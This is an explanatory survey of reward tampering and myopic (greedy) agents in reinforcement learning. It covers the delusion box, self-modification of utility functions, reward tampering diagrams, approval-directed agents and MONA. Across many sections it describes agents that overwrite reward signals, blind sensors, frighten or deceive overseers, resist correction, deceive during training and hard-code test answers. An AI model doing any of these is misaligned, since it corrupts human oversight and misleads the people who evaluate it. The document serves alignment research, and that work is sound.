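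At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent is greedy and relies on the guess for everything after the present step. If the guess is exact, the score the agent maximises is Q*. Cheng and colleagues start with a low λ and raise it as the agent gains experience, so a bad guess does less harm over time.

In one illustration, an agent moves left or right along a row of ten cells. The values of a random policy worked better as a guess at the optimal values, V*, than those of a short-sighted policy, even though the random policy did worse from the starting cell. The random policy's values rose and fell along the row in the same pattern as V*, and this pattern mattered more than the size of the values.

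### Giving the same score to a planner

A score that already contains foresight can mislead an agent that plans. Suppose an evaluator gives 9 points each time the agent picks up the key, 10 for opening the chest, 1 for the coin, and 0 for dropping the key. A greedy agent picks up the key instead of taking the coin, then opens the chest instead of dropping the key.

A planner with γ = 0.9 adds up the discounted scores. Picking up the key and then opening the chest gives 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. Picking up the key at every other step forever gives 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47, so the planner never opens the chest. The 9 was the discounted value of opening the chest one step later, but the planner counts it as a separate reward each time it picks up the key.

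Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a small amount of confusion between means and ends can produce the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states and an agent that maximises its average reward per step.

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the instrumental goal, with a small chance of success at each step |
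| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Return to the common state |

Suppose M is 100 and the agent needs 98 attempts on average to leave the common state. A full circuit then takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.99 per step, which is the best possible result. Suppose the designer, or a system that learns rewards from people, then gives the instrumental goal a score of 5 because it leads somewhere good. A full circuit now scores 105 in 100 steps, or 1.05 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal scores 5 per step, so the planner stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

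Marklund and colleagues say that a score conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

$$(1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V^*$$

for some β above 0 and at most 1. Here $r$ is the true reward and V* measures how much more reward a state promises than the long-run average would bring. They show that for any fixed minimum β, however small, the planner ends up with the average of −1 once M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

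Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions behind this result. Some states must have a high reward but be impossible to visit often, like the terminal goal. Other states must have a high value and a reward well below average, and be possible to visit often, like the instrumental goal. The researchers expect similar failures in many environments that meet both conditions, but their theorem covers only the three-state example. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, but they mention a video game in which an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

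In the three-state example, V* is harmful only when the agent sums it over time steps. If the common state counts as 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 and the terminal goal about 99. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected V* at the next step follows the optimal policy, because it keeps trying to leave the common state and then moves on from the instrumental goal. A planner that treats the same values as rewards stays at the instrumental goal and collects about 97 at every step, because moving on would mean spending most of its time in the common state.

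The optimal advantage avoids this problem when it is exact. Moving on from the instrumental goal would score 0 and staying there would score about −2, so a planner would move on too. But small errors can bring the loops back. If a learned estimate gives the best action in several states 0.1 instead of 0, an undiscounted planner can circle among those states forever and collect an unlimited total. If it gives them −0.1, the planner will finish as soon as it can, even when the task requires it to continue. Such errors don't affect a greedy agent, because it compares actions only within one state, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change their ranking.

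Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that was greedy on a learned advantage with one that planned using the same function as a reward. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better. When they shifted the advantage estimates so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0, they found no difference between the agents.

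### Where the foresight is computed

A greedy agent is optimal if, and only if, the action it takes in each state it reaches has the highest Q* there. The score doesn't have to equal Q*, as long as it ranks the right action highest. Scoring the key 2 works as well as scoring it 9, since the coin scores 1. In tasks such as weather forecasting, the raw score already ranks the right action highest.

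In other tasks the right action depends on what happens later, so the score has to reflect that. A designer might choose a score that works in one environment by luck, but Wang and colleagues' first proposition shows that no fixed ranking works in every environment. Any method that reliably produces good scores for different environments must therefore use information about what actions lead to.

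This work can be done before the agent acts, and by something other than the agent. Value iteration can fill in a table, a program can learn an evaluator from the results of search, and a person can judge an action by its likely consequences. Sometimes a simple formula is enough. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, as Klassen presents it, an agent crosses an open grid, losing 1 point per step, and each attempted move goes the right way about 80% of the time. A good estimate of V* is then minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell eight steps away has a value of about −10. The formula relies on its author's knowledge that the grid is open, so if someone built a wall across it, a greedy agent could follow the formula into a dead end.

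Designers can also put the foresight in before the agent starts learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn estimates of Q* from experience. One receives shaping points while it learns, and the other receives none but starts with each state's estimates raised by that state's potential. Wiewiora proves that, given the same experiences, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts and choose their next actions with the same probabilities.

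The agent also inherits the mistakes of whoever supplied the foresight. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes an agent that learns a person's judgements of advantage and acts greedily on them. Its policy is optimal according to that person's beliefs about where actions lead, but it can fall short of the true optimum if those beliefs are wrong. Correct beliefs can also go out of date. If someone empties the chest, a greedy agent will keep fetching the key until something recomputes the 9.

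## When a greedy agent would tamper with its own score

A greedy agent has a motive to tamper with its score only if doing so raises that score immediately by more than any honest action would. That depends on which parts of the scoring process the agent can reach, and on whether its interference takes effect before the score for the current action arrives.

### What an agent can interfere with

A score usually reaches an agent in stages. A sensor or a person observes what happened, an evaluator turns the observation into a number, and some channel delivers the number to the agent. The agent can interfere at any stage.

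| Target | Example | If it pays in the same step | If it pays only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score signal | Overwriting the memory cell that holds the score | Motive | No motive |
| The observations | Taping a picture of a clean floor over the camera | Motive, if the score depends on the camera | No motive |
| The agent's own evaluator | Installing a scoring program that always returns the maximum | Motive, if the new program scores the present action | No motive |
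| The person who judges | Frightening or deceiving the person | Motive, if the person gives the score afterwards | No motive |

The last column means only that the later payoff gives the agent no reason to tamper. The agent may still tamper by accident, or because the same action scores well for another reason.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, use a finer classification that includes the agent's beliefs. They show that the motive to tamper depends on the agent's design. If the reward comes straight from the state of the world, the agent gains nothing by corrupting its observations. But a cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Designers can instead base the reward on what the robot believes about the floor, since closing its eyes gives it no reason to believe that the dirt has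 gone. A robot that can edit its own memory can still give itself the belief that the floor is clean.

Majha and colleagues also ran simulations on grids of 7 to 20 squares a side. In one, a special tile replaced the agent's reward signal with a number of about 10¹⁶. Their agents sometimes missed the tile, but went for it consistently once they planned far enough ahead. A greedy agent would go for the tile only if it were already on a neighbouring square and the move onto the tile immediately gave the large reward.

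A person can be an easier target than a sensor. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. The agent could threaten or deceive Bob, or get someone else to replace him. A greedy agent has a motive to threaten Bob if the threat will make him push the button within the same step. Replacing him would probably take longer, so the greedy agent would leave him in his job. One-step training doesn't remove the motive for quick manipulation. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme example of an agent that alters its overseer's brain chemistry to win approval.

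### Four versions of the switch

In the coin game, the agent can take a coin worth 1, fetch a key to a chest worth 10, or flip a switch that adds 100 to its counter at every later step. The agent uses the greedy rule in all four versions below, and only the scores differ.

| What the agent maximises | Coin | Key | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw score, with a switch that pays only later | 1 | 0 | 0 | Coin |
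| The raw score, with a switch that pays 100 in the same step | 1 | 0 | 100 | Switch |
| The long-run value of the counter reading, with γ = 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 900 | Switch |
| A judgement of progress on the task | 1 | 9 | 0 | Key |

The 900 is the discounted value of the later payments. They are worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 at the next step, which is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 now. This agent values the switch because of the same foresight that makes it value the key.

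In the last version, the evaluator gives the key a score of 9 because it leads to the chest, and the switch a score of 0 because flipping it achieves nothing useful. The evaluator must understand both the chest and the switch to score them this way. If it judged progress by reading the counter, the agent would flip the switch again.

The 900 also depends on the agent's values being exact. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on agents that plan with a learned model of the world, argues that learned values need not make an agent want the reward signal itself. When a reward comes as a surprise, learning gives credit to whatever the agent was attending to, such as opening a chest. Once the agent can predict the reward well from chests, the surprises stop, and so does the learning. The agent may later discover that a switch produces the same signal and still not want to flip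 it. The essay doesn't rule out that an agent could come to want the signal, but predicts at most a weak drive for reward that competes with other desires. An agent that is greedy on learned values might therefore leave the switch alone if it never flipped it during training.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. The world returns an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. The box runs the program on that observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to output a reward of 1 whatever happens.

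The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to this, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, because without a box the honest action could pay up to 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is about 67% if honest work scores 0.5, and about 91% if it scores 0.9. An agent that scores higher through honest work may need to be more certain before it uses the box, but a sufficiently certain agent will use it unless honest work already gets the maximum score.

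Ring and Orseau's agent adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps. A greedy agent, which counts only one step, will use the box too, because the box alters the reward in the same step as the action.

Two of the other agents they consider will do the same, one with a goal to reach and one that tries to predict its observations. The predictor can make the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The proof that greedy forecasting is optimal doesn't cover this case, because the box lets the agent influence what it observes. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to use the box constantly, because doctored observations would stop it from learning about the world.

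Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The box gives it the maximum reward for as long as its code is intact, so it only has to protect its code.

This doesn't follow for a greedy agent. It would set the box to 1 at every step but not try to stop a technician who was about to delete its code, because the reward it would lose belongs to later steps. A greedy agent with a delusion box would be useless but probably easier to switch off than a planner with one. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems, and the survival argument allows only one alternative program to replace the agent's code.

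### A single choice is enough

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses an even simpler model, in which the agent takes one action and receives one reward. In its chess example, a referee assigns a true reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the agent receives only its sensor's reading. If an action makes the sensor read 1 regardless of the result, an agent that maximises the sensor's reading takes it. This agent has no later steps to consider, so its wireheading can't result from long-term planning.

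Everitt and Hutter propose that the agent treat rewards as evidence about what its designers want. It starts with several candidate utility functions, which assign a value to each state of the world, and uses the rewards it observes to work out which is correct. They call this value reinforcement learning.

Without a further restriction, it doesn't help. Suppose the agent can reach either a neutral position or a lost one. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. If it loses on purpose and makes its sensor report 1, it will become certain that losing is worth 1. The agent judges the outcome by the beliefs it will have afterwards, so it expects to gain 1 by losing and 0 by playing for the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unrestricted agent of this kind gives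 every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For every state an action might lead to, the agent compares the probability of observing each reward with the probability that the reward is correct, given its present beliefs about the utility function. It may take the action only if these probabilities match in every such state. Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 but thinks there is only a one-third chance that 1 is the correct reward for losing.

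They prove that, among the permitted actions, the agent chooses by the state of the world and its present beliefs. Losing is then worth

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

and the agent prefers the neutral position. The designers don't need to list the actions that count as wireheading, but they do need the two sets of probabilities to match whenever the sensor is honest.

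Everitt and Hutter also tried this on a toy problem with 20 states, made by combining five situations with four sensor conditions. One condition always reported the maximum reward of 3, and the ordinary agent always chose a state with that condition. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with honest sensors.

The proof covers only a single choice, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for future work. They consider a simpler design in which the agent judges each state directly by its current beliefs about the utility function. They reject it for agents that plan, because such an agent would try to stop itself from learning so that its later actions served its current aims. A greedy agent has no such reason.

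### Rewriting the evaluator

An agent might also tamper with the program it uses to judge outcomes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command instead of a move, which makes its utility function return 1 for any outcome.

In the paper's model, the agent chooses an action in the world and a utility function for the next step at the same time. The paper compares three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function and assumes it will keep choosing actions in the same way. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that changing this function will affect its later actions.

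| Agent | What it does if it values the future | What it does if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Rewrites its utility function to return the maximum | The same |
| Ignorant | Has no preference between rewriting it and leaving it alone | The same |
| Realistic | Makes only changes that leave its actions optimal | Has no preference |

The theorems assume that γ is between 0 and 1. The last column comes from setting γ to 0 in the formulas for the value of an action:

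$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}[u_{t+1}(h) + \gamma V], \qquad Q_{\text{other}} = \mathbb{E}[u_t(h) + \gamma V]$$

Here $h$ is the history up to and including the outcome of the present action, $u_t$ is the present utility function and $u_{t+1}$ is the one the agent chooses for the next step. In the hedonistic formula, $u_{t+1}$ is used to score the present outcome, so the agent can raise its immediate score by rewriting the function. In the other formula, rewriting can affect only $V$, the value of what comes later, and $V$ drops out when γ is 0.

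The realistic agent avoids harmful changes because of $V$. If the chess agent rewrote its utility function to return 1 for everything, it would no longer try to win. The future would then be worse by its present utility function, so the action that makes the change has a lower value. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids harmful changes, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges the future by its present utility function.

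A greedy agent can't meet this condition in any useful way. Even if it knows exactly what damage a change would do and judges outcomes by its present utility function, it gives later damage no weight when it chooses. Unlike the realistic agent, it has no reason to avoid rewriting its evaluator, though it also lacks the hedonistic agent's motive to do so.

Small differences in timing can decide whether an agent tampers. Heinisch discusses the "Simpleton Gambit", an offer of maximum utility in return for becoming a program that always takes the same default action. One of Heinisch's agents judges each step by the utility function it has at that step, and accepts if the later gain outweighs the present loss. With γ = 0 the later gain has no weight, so the agent refuses if accepting lowers its present utility. The hedonistic agent described above would accept, because its new utility function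 already applies to the present step.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information it receives. So a realistic chess agent might still hack the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

### Finding motives with causal diagrams

The later paper *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses both kinds of tampering in the same framework. It uses diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent can have a motive to change something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. Even with such a path, the agent may not have a motive, because the diagram shows only that an influence is possible.

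We can adapt a diagram to a greedy agent by removing every reward except the first one that its present action can affect. This removes any motive that depends on later rewards. But two paths that the 2021 analysis highlights remain, because both lead from an action to the next reward. One goes to the reward function and then directly to the reward, and the other goes through the sensors and the observation. A self-driving car would be tampering with its inputs if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination and then stopped driving.

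The main example in the analysis is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the reward function mistakenly gives 1 point for each rock and subtracts 1 for each diamond. The agent can correct this by visiting a user, or it can step on tiles that reverse the sign of either reward. An ordinary agent's best plan is to make rocks and diamonds each worth 1 point and collect them all.

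A greedy agent has less reason to use the tiles. If a diamond is already in the goal area and the change takes effect at once, stepping on the diamond tile raises the agent's score from −1 to 1. If the goal area is empty, stepping on the tile doesn't change the score.

One solution is to make the agent judge future states by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that the behaviour of a planner with this design depends on whether it takes into account how a changed reward function would affect its later actions. If it does, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a correction would interfere with its current aim. If it doesn't, it neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

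A greedy agent with this design does not consider its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid correction. It may still fail to collect any diamonds, since pushing one to the goal area could take several moves that score nothing.

In one respect, a greedy agent has less reason to behave well than a planner. If the agent and its evaluator use the same camera, a planner that covers the camera loses information it needs for later actions, so it has some reason to keep the camera working. A greedy agent would cover the camera for any immediate gain.

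### Having no motive is not protection

A greedy agent that has no motive to tamper with its evaluator also has no motive to protect it, so it is easier for its engineers to correct than many planners are. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that a planning agent will by default sabotage any process that edits its desires, because it will want to keep pursuing its current ones. The drawback is that a greedy agent also has no reason to stop anyone else from changing its evaluator.

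A greedy agent may also damage its own evaluator. In their 2016 analysis of self-modification, Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. Suppose a greedy rover can drive over the rock or around it, and the damage will affect its score only later. If both routes score the same now, the rover chooses arbitrarily. If driving over the rock scores 0.01 more for speed, the rover does so, even if this ruins its computer.

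Everitt and Hutter similarly warn that their restricted agent could still wirehead by accident, or someone else could tamper with its reward. In their chess example, the agent may choose the neutral position with a sensor that always reports 0, because it expected a reward of 0 there anyway. They think such accidents are unlikely, because tampering normally takes deliberate effort that the agent could spend on something better. For a greedy agent, that effort deters tampering only if it lowers the present score.

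Designers could subtract points immediately for any action that puts the evaluator at risk. A greedy rover would then avoid the rock, but only if whoever set the penalty had foreseen the danger.

### How long is a step?

The length of a step determines how far ahead a greedy agent looks, so whether tampering raises its immediate score depends on what counts as one step. Everitt and colleagues remark in their 2021 analysis that dividing continuous time into sufficiently short steps should make little difference. This is reasonable for a planner, which, unlike a greedy agent, can add up rewards over as many steps as necessary.

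Suppose a greedy agent could raise its score by breaking into the computer that stores the score. If each step is one keystroke, the break-in takes hundreds of steps and only the last one raises the score. The agent therefore has no reason to start, although it would press the last key if all the others had already been pressed. If each step is a full day's work, the entire break-in is a single action with an immediate reward.

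Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, study an agent that plans only within one episode. It shares a sealed room with an operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can raise its reward before the episode ends. They prove that with a severe enough penalty on world models that use a lot of memory, the agent will, with probability close to 1, eventually have no motive to seek power outside the room. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true model. The agent may still deceive the operator inside the room.

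### Agents that reason about their other steps

A greedy agent might still act for the sake of other time steps if it believes that doing so raises its present score. *Open Problems with Myopia* explores this with a game in which pressing a button gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode. Not pressing the button represents deception.

Suppose the agent at each step reasons the same way as the agents before and after it. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so its total for this step is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and its total is 0. Refraining therefore appears to be worth 9 points more, even to an agent that cares only about the present step. This is an example of superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that others who reason alike will choose the same way.

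Whether this argument works depends on the agent's decision theory, the rule it uses to connect its choices with outcomes. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes. Pressing the button now can't change what the predecessor did, so a greedy agent that follows this theory presses it.

Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect without any reasoning about copies. Suppose pressing gives +1 now but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability $p$ to being past that step expects $1 - 10p$ from pressing, so it refrains if $p$ is above 10%. An agent in training might likewise behave deceptively because it thinks it may already be in use outside training.

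*Open Problems with Myopia* gives another example, in which two short-sighted agents can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1, so an agent facing a cooperator gets more by defecting. But if there is a 50% chance that the agents' actions are swapped, each gets 0.5 on average when they choose differently, so an agent facing a cooperator gets more by cooperating.

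In another variant, the agent can press STOP, which gives it 1 point and ends the game, or DEFERENCE, which takes 1 point from it and gives the previous agent 10. The agent might suspect that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and press DEFERENCE to improve its chances of existing. Without that suspicion, an agent that already exists seems to have no reason to defer.

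The essay suggests giving agents a "dumb decision theory" that always defects against copies, never doubts which step it is in and never rewrites itself to reason differently. Causal decision theory meets some of these requirements, but the essay predicts that a causal agent would replace it with a theory that earns more. A greedy agent has no motive to do this if the benefits come only later. A commenter on the essay doubts that designers could control an agent's beliefs about its situation precisely enough, since an agent can be certain of where it is and still believe that it is in a simulation.

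Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026) whether an AI that seeks reward would care about a reward that someone computes and awards much later, perhaps with the help of a superintelligent AI. Distant parties could influence an agent that counts any reward for its present action in its present score, no matter when the reward arrives. An agent that is greedy in the sense used here would have to ignore rewards that arrive after the current step.

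The same issue arises with how training assigns credit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an agent that cares only about the credit its current action will receive. In ordinary reinforcement learning this credit includes later rewards, which gives the agent a reason to look ahead, but one-step training removes that reason.

Selection among agents can also favour long horizons. *Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical case in which 100 AI stamp collectors train in parallel. Updates every 10 days reinforce only behaviour that gains stamps within the same 10 days. Every 50 days, a second process replaces the 50 worst collectors with copies of the 50 best. A collector that gives up some stamps in the first 10 days to gain many more by day 50 is more likely to survive this selection, even though the 10-day updates give it no credit for the later stamps.

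## Who could supply the score in a messy environment

In chess and Go, the rules fix what a position is, which moves are legal and who has won. Programmers could therefore write an evaluator for the chess computer Deep Blue by hand, and DeepMind could train one for its Go program AlphaGo. Neither evaluator was perfect, but a program can play as many games as it needs to find the faults. An agent running a business has no list of legal moves and may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. A greedy agent needs a score that already contains the foresight, and nobody knows how to write one for a messy environment like this. That is the main reason to expect greedy agents to extend poorly to such environments.

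Even simple goals are hard to score when the agent sees only part of its environment. Suppose a warehouse robot scores a point for every full shelf its camera can see. A greedy robot will stand in front of a full shelf, because turning away to fill another one lowers its score. The designers could base the score on the robot's beliefs instead, as with the cleaning robot that closes its eyes. They would then need to know how the robot's internal model represents a shelf, and their formula might stop working once the robot learned a better representation.

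Slow consequences are harder to deal with. If a company hires someone in January, it may not know until December whether this was a good idea, and by then hundreds of other decisions have affected the result. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent also struggles to work out which actions led to the result, but it can at least learn from it in December, whereas a greedy agent needs a score in January. A greedy agent also won't try an unfamiliar action just to find out what happens, as the bandit proofs showed.

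### Learned evaluators and their errors

If nobody can write the score as a formula, a model can learn it from examples that people have judged. This evaluator can learn concepts that are hard to define, such as politeness, and its designers can correct it later with more examples. But its judgements are reliable only for actions similar to those it learned from, and in an open-ended environment the agent will keep finding unfamiliar ones. The guarantees for approximate values hold only if the error is at most ε everywhere, and nobody knows what ε is for a learned evaluator facing unfamiliar actions.

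A greedy agent makes the evaluator's errors more harmful by always taking the action with the highest score, which can be high because the action is good or because the evaluator overrates it. Suppose the evaluator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. One action is truly worth 3 points and all the others are worth 0. The agent picks the good action about nine times in ten when there are ten to choose from. It picks it less than one time in twenty when there are a million, because some of the worthless actions will have been overrated by 4 or 5 points.

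A robot with four possible moves therefore has little opportunity to exploit its evaluator, but an agent that writes text has a great deal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. No agent could score them all, but a capable one can work out what kind of reply the evaluator overrates. A horizon of one doesn't prevent this, because it happens within a single choice.

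Real errors are not independent, and the action that fools an evaluator may be harmless nonsense. Many systems also don't search for the highest score when they act, because they use the evaluator only for feedback during training. But they can still learn to exploit its errors during that training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model trained to name the features behind a decision. Training with an exact reward raised its true score on new problems from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With a weakened evaluator, the evaluator's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In one late example, the model cited eight features when only three mattered, which guaranteed that the list was sufficient to explain the decision. Padding a list takes no long-term plan, so a greedy agent would have the same reason to do it.

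### What counts as one action

A chess player makes one move at a time, but office work has no such obvious unit. As the break-in example showed, calling an agent greedy means little until someone specifies how long a step is.

| One step | What the evaluator must judge | What the agent can do within the step |
|---|---|---|
| A keystroke | Whether one character helps a project that will take a month | Almost nothing |
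| A reply, or one change to a program | Whether it is a useful contribution | Flatter the reader, or write code that only appears to work |
| A month's project | Whether the finished work is good | Make long plans, gather resources and tamper with the evaluator |

Short steps are hard to score. Hardly anyone could say how much a single letter contributes to a business plan. A month-long project is easier to judge in one sense, because the evaluator can look at the finished product, but it also gives the agent the most freedom.

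In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present a Google DeepMind method that combines one-step training with approval feedback. They treat a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could take into account. They think most environments have a natural step, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website. But a natural step can still be unsafe. In a programming task, an agent can look at the tests its program must pass and write code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. It can do this in one turn, so one-step training doesn't prevent it.

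Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no longer than the largest unit the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely shorter than the time the agent would need to do something unacceptable. The right length therefore depends on the agent. A weak agent might safely work for a long time between scores, but a very capable one might do serious damage in hours or less, and they admit that nobody knows how short its steps would have to be.

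Designers can also keep the step short and let the agent count the scores of the next $M$ steps, using approval to account for everything after that. Unlike a discount factor, this gives the near future considerable weight and cuts off the rest. An agent that looks two steps ahead on Monday cares about Tuesday's score, which depends on what it will do on Tuesday, when it will also care about Wednesday's score. Wednesday's score can therefore influence Monday's choice indirectly, despite the cut-off. Farquhar and colleagues say that this effect is hard to predict, though they expect it to be milder than full planning.

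### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using a person's judgement as the score. In the example in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur has no goal beyond this. If Hugh wants to build a house, Arthur orders bricks because Hugh would approve of ordering bricks, and only Hugh may have a plan for the house. Hugh doesn't need to rate every action himself, because Arthur can learn to predict his ratings from examples. *recent ai safety work*, an online discussion of the proposal, points out that this doesn't require simulating Hugh any more than pursuing a goal requires simulating the universe.

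If Arthur's estimates are right, no other procedure could choose actions that Hugh would rate more highly. Arbital adds that this doesn't make Arthur optimal. If Hugh is a mediocre chess player, Arthur will play the moves Hugh would favour after long thought, even if Arthur could have found better ones.

The rating that matters is the one Hugh would give a proposed action if he considered it in advance, whether or not Arthur ever takes it. An agent scored on the number Hugh types in afterwards could raise it by frightening him first. Arthur has no reason to do this, because Hugh would give a low rating to a proposal to frighten him. This assumes that Arthur has learned to predict the right rating. If its examples include ratings that Hugh typed while frightened or deceived, Arthur might learn to predict high ratings for frightening people.

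Christiano groups this design with agents that imitate the user and agents that learn the user's narrow, short-term preferences. Arbital calls all three "act-based" and suggests that they are robust to certain errors, since an agent with even a very vague understanding of people could guess that they would object to killing. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong long-term goal lacks this safeguard.

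Hugh's time is the obvious bottleneck. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a way to use very little of it. One learning program proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the other 1% of cases, a second program can challenge the proposal, and a person scores it only if it is challenged. The first program chooses as if every proposal will be scored, so rare checks can still shape all its actions. The person may also ask other approval-directed agents, set to be more cautious, for help in judging the proposal.

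### Ngo's case against one-step training

In 2020 the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued about whether this kind of training is worthwhile. Ngo thought it made the supervisor's job much harder without making the agent clearly safer. Shah defended the training, and later worked on the method of Farquhar and colleagues.

Ngo first considered an ideal supervisor who knows the true reward $R$. The best approval this supervisor can give is Q*, the long-run value of each action. One agent learns from $R$ with a long horizon, and another learns from Q* one step at a time. Both do well if they can estimate Q*, which in a complicated world probably requires reasoning about distant consequences. Ngo therefore saw no reason to expect the second agent to think differently from the first.

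He then ran the argument in reverse. Let $M(s, a)$ be any approval function, however the supervisor arrived at it. Define a reward

$$R(s, a) = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

This is Bellman's equation rearranged, with $M$ in place of Q*. A planner that maximises the discounted sum of this reward has $M$ as its Q*, so it makes the same choices as the greedy agent that maximises $M$.

In the coin game with γ = 0.9, suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for the coin, 9 for fetching the key and 10 for opening the chest. The conversion gives the coin a reward of 1, the key 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and the chest 10, which are the original scores. Now suppose the supervisor wrongly gives the switch an approval of 20, and that flipping it leaves the agent where it was. The greedy agent flips the switch because 20 is the highest approval. The conversion does not correct the supervisor's mistake.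 It gives the switch a reward of 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2, and the planner also flips it because 2 points at every step for ever are worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

Shah accepted the mathematics but saw no reason to convert approval into a reward. Approval already indicates which actions deserve credit. The conversion discards that information, and the planner then has to recover it.

The conversion alone also doesn't show that an approval function is dangerous. If a supervisor gave every action a random approval, the conversion would turn those numbers into a reward too, and the random agent would count as a planner maximising it, but nobody would expect that agent to seize power. Whether an approval function is dangerous depends on how the supervisor produces it, which most of the rest of the argument was about.

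### The email and the novel

An email illustrates Ngo's practical objection. An agent sends one, and the supervisor has to judge whether that was a good idea. With a long horizon, the supervisor can give it a score of 0 and wait. When a reply shows how well the email worked, the supervisor rewards the agent, and the learning algorithm passes some of the credit back to the email. In one-step training, the supervisor has to score the email immediately, before any reply arrives.

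For AlphaGo, this would have required a supervisor who understood the merit of each move, whereas DeepMind needed only a rule for recognising a win. Ngo estimated that training it this way would have delayed it by years or decades. In general, he thought the supervisor would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

Shah replied that someone has to predict the long-term effects, because nobody can wait 100 years to score an action. If the supervisor doesn't predict them, the agent will, and the agent may not choose actions by what people consider good. Ngo agreed that plans lasting decades need forecasts. But he expected many important consequences to show up within minutes, and even a deployed agent could receive a reward for something it did a month earlier.

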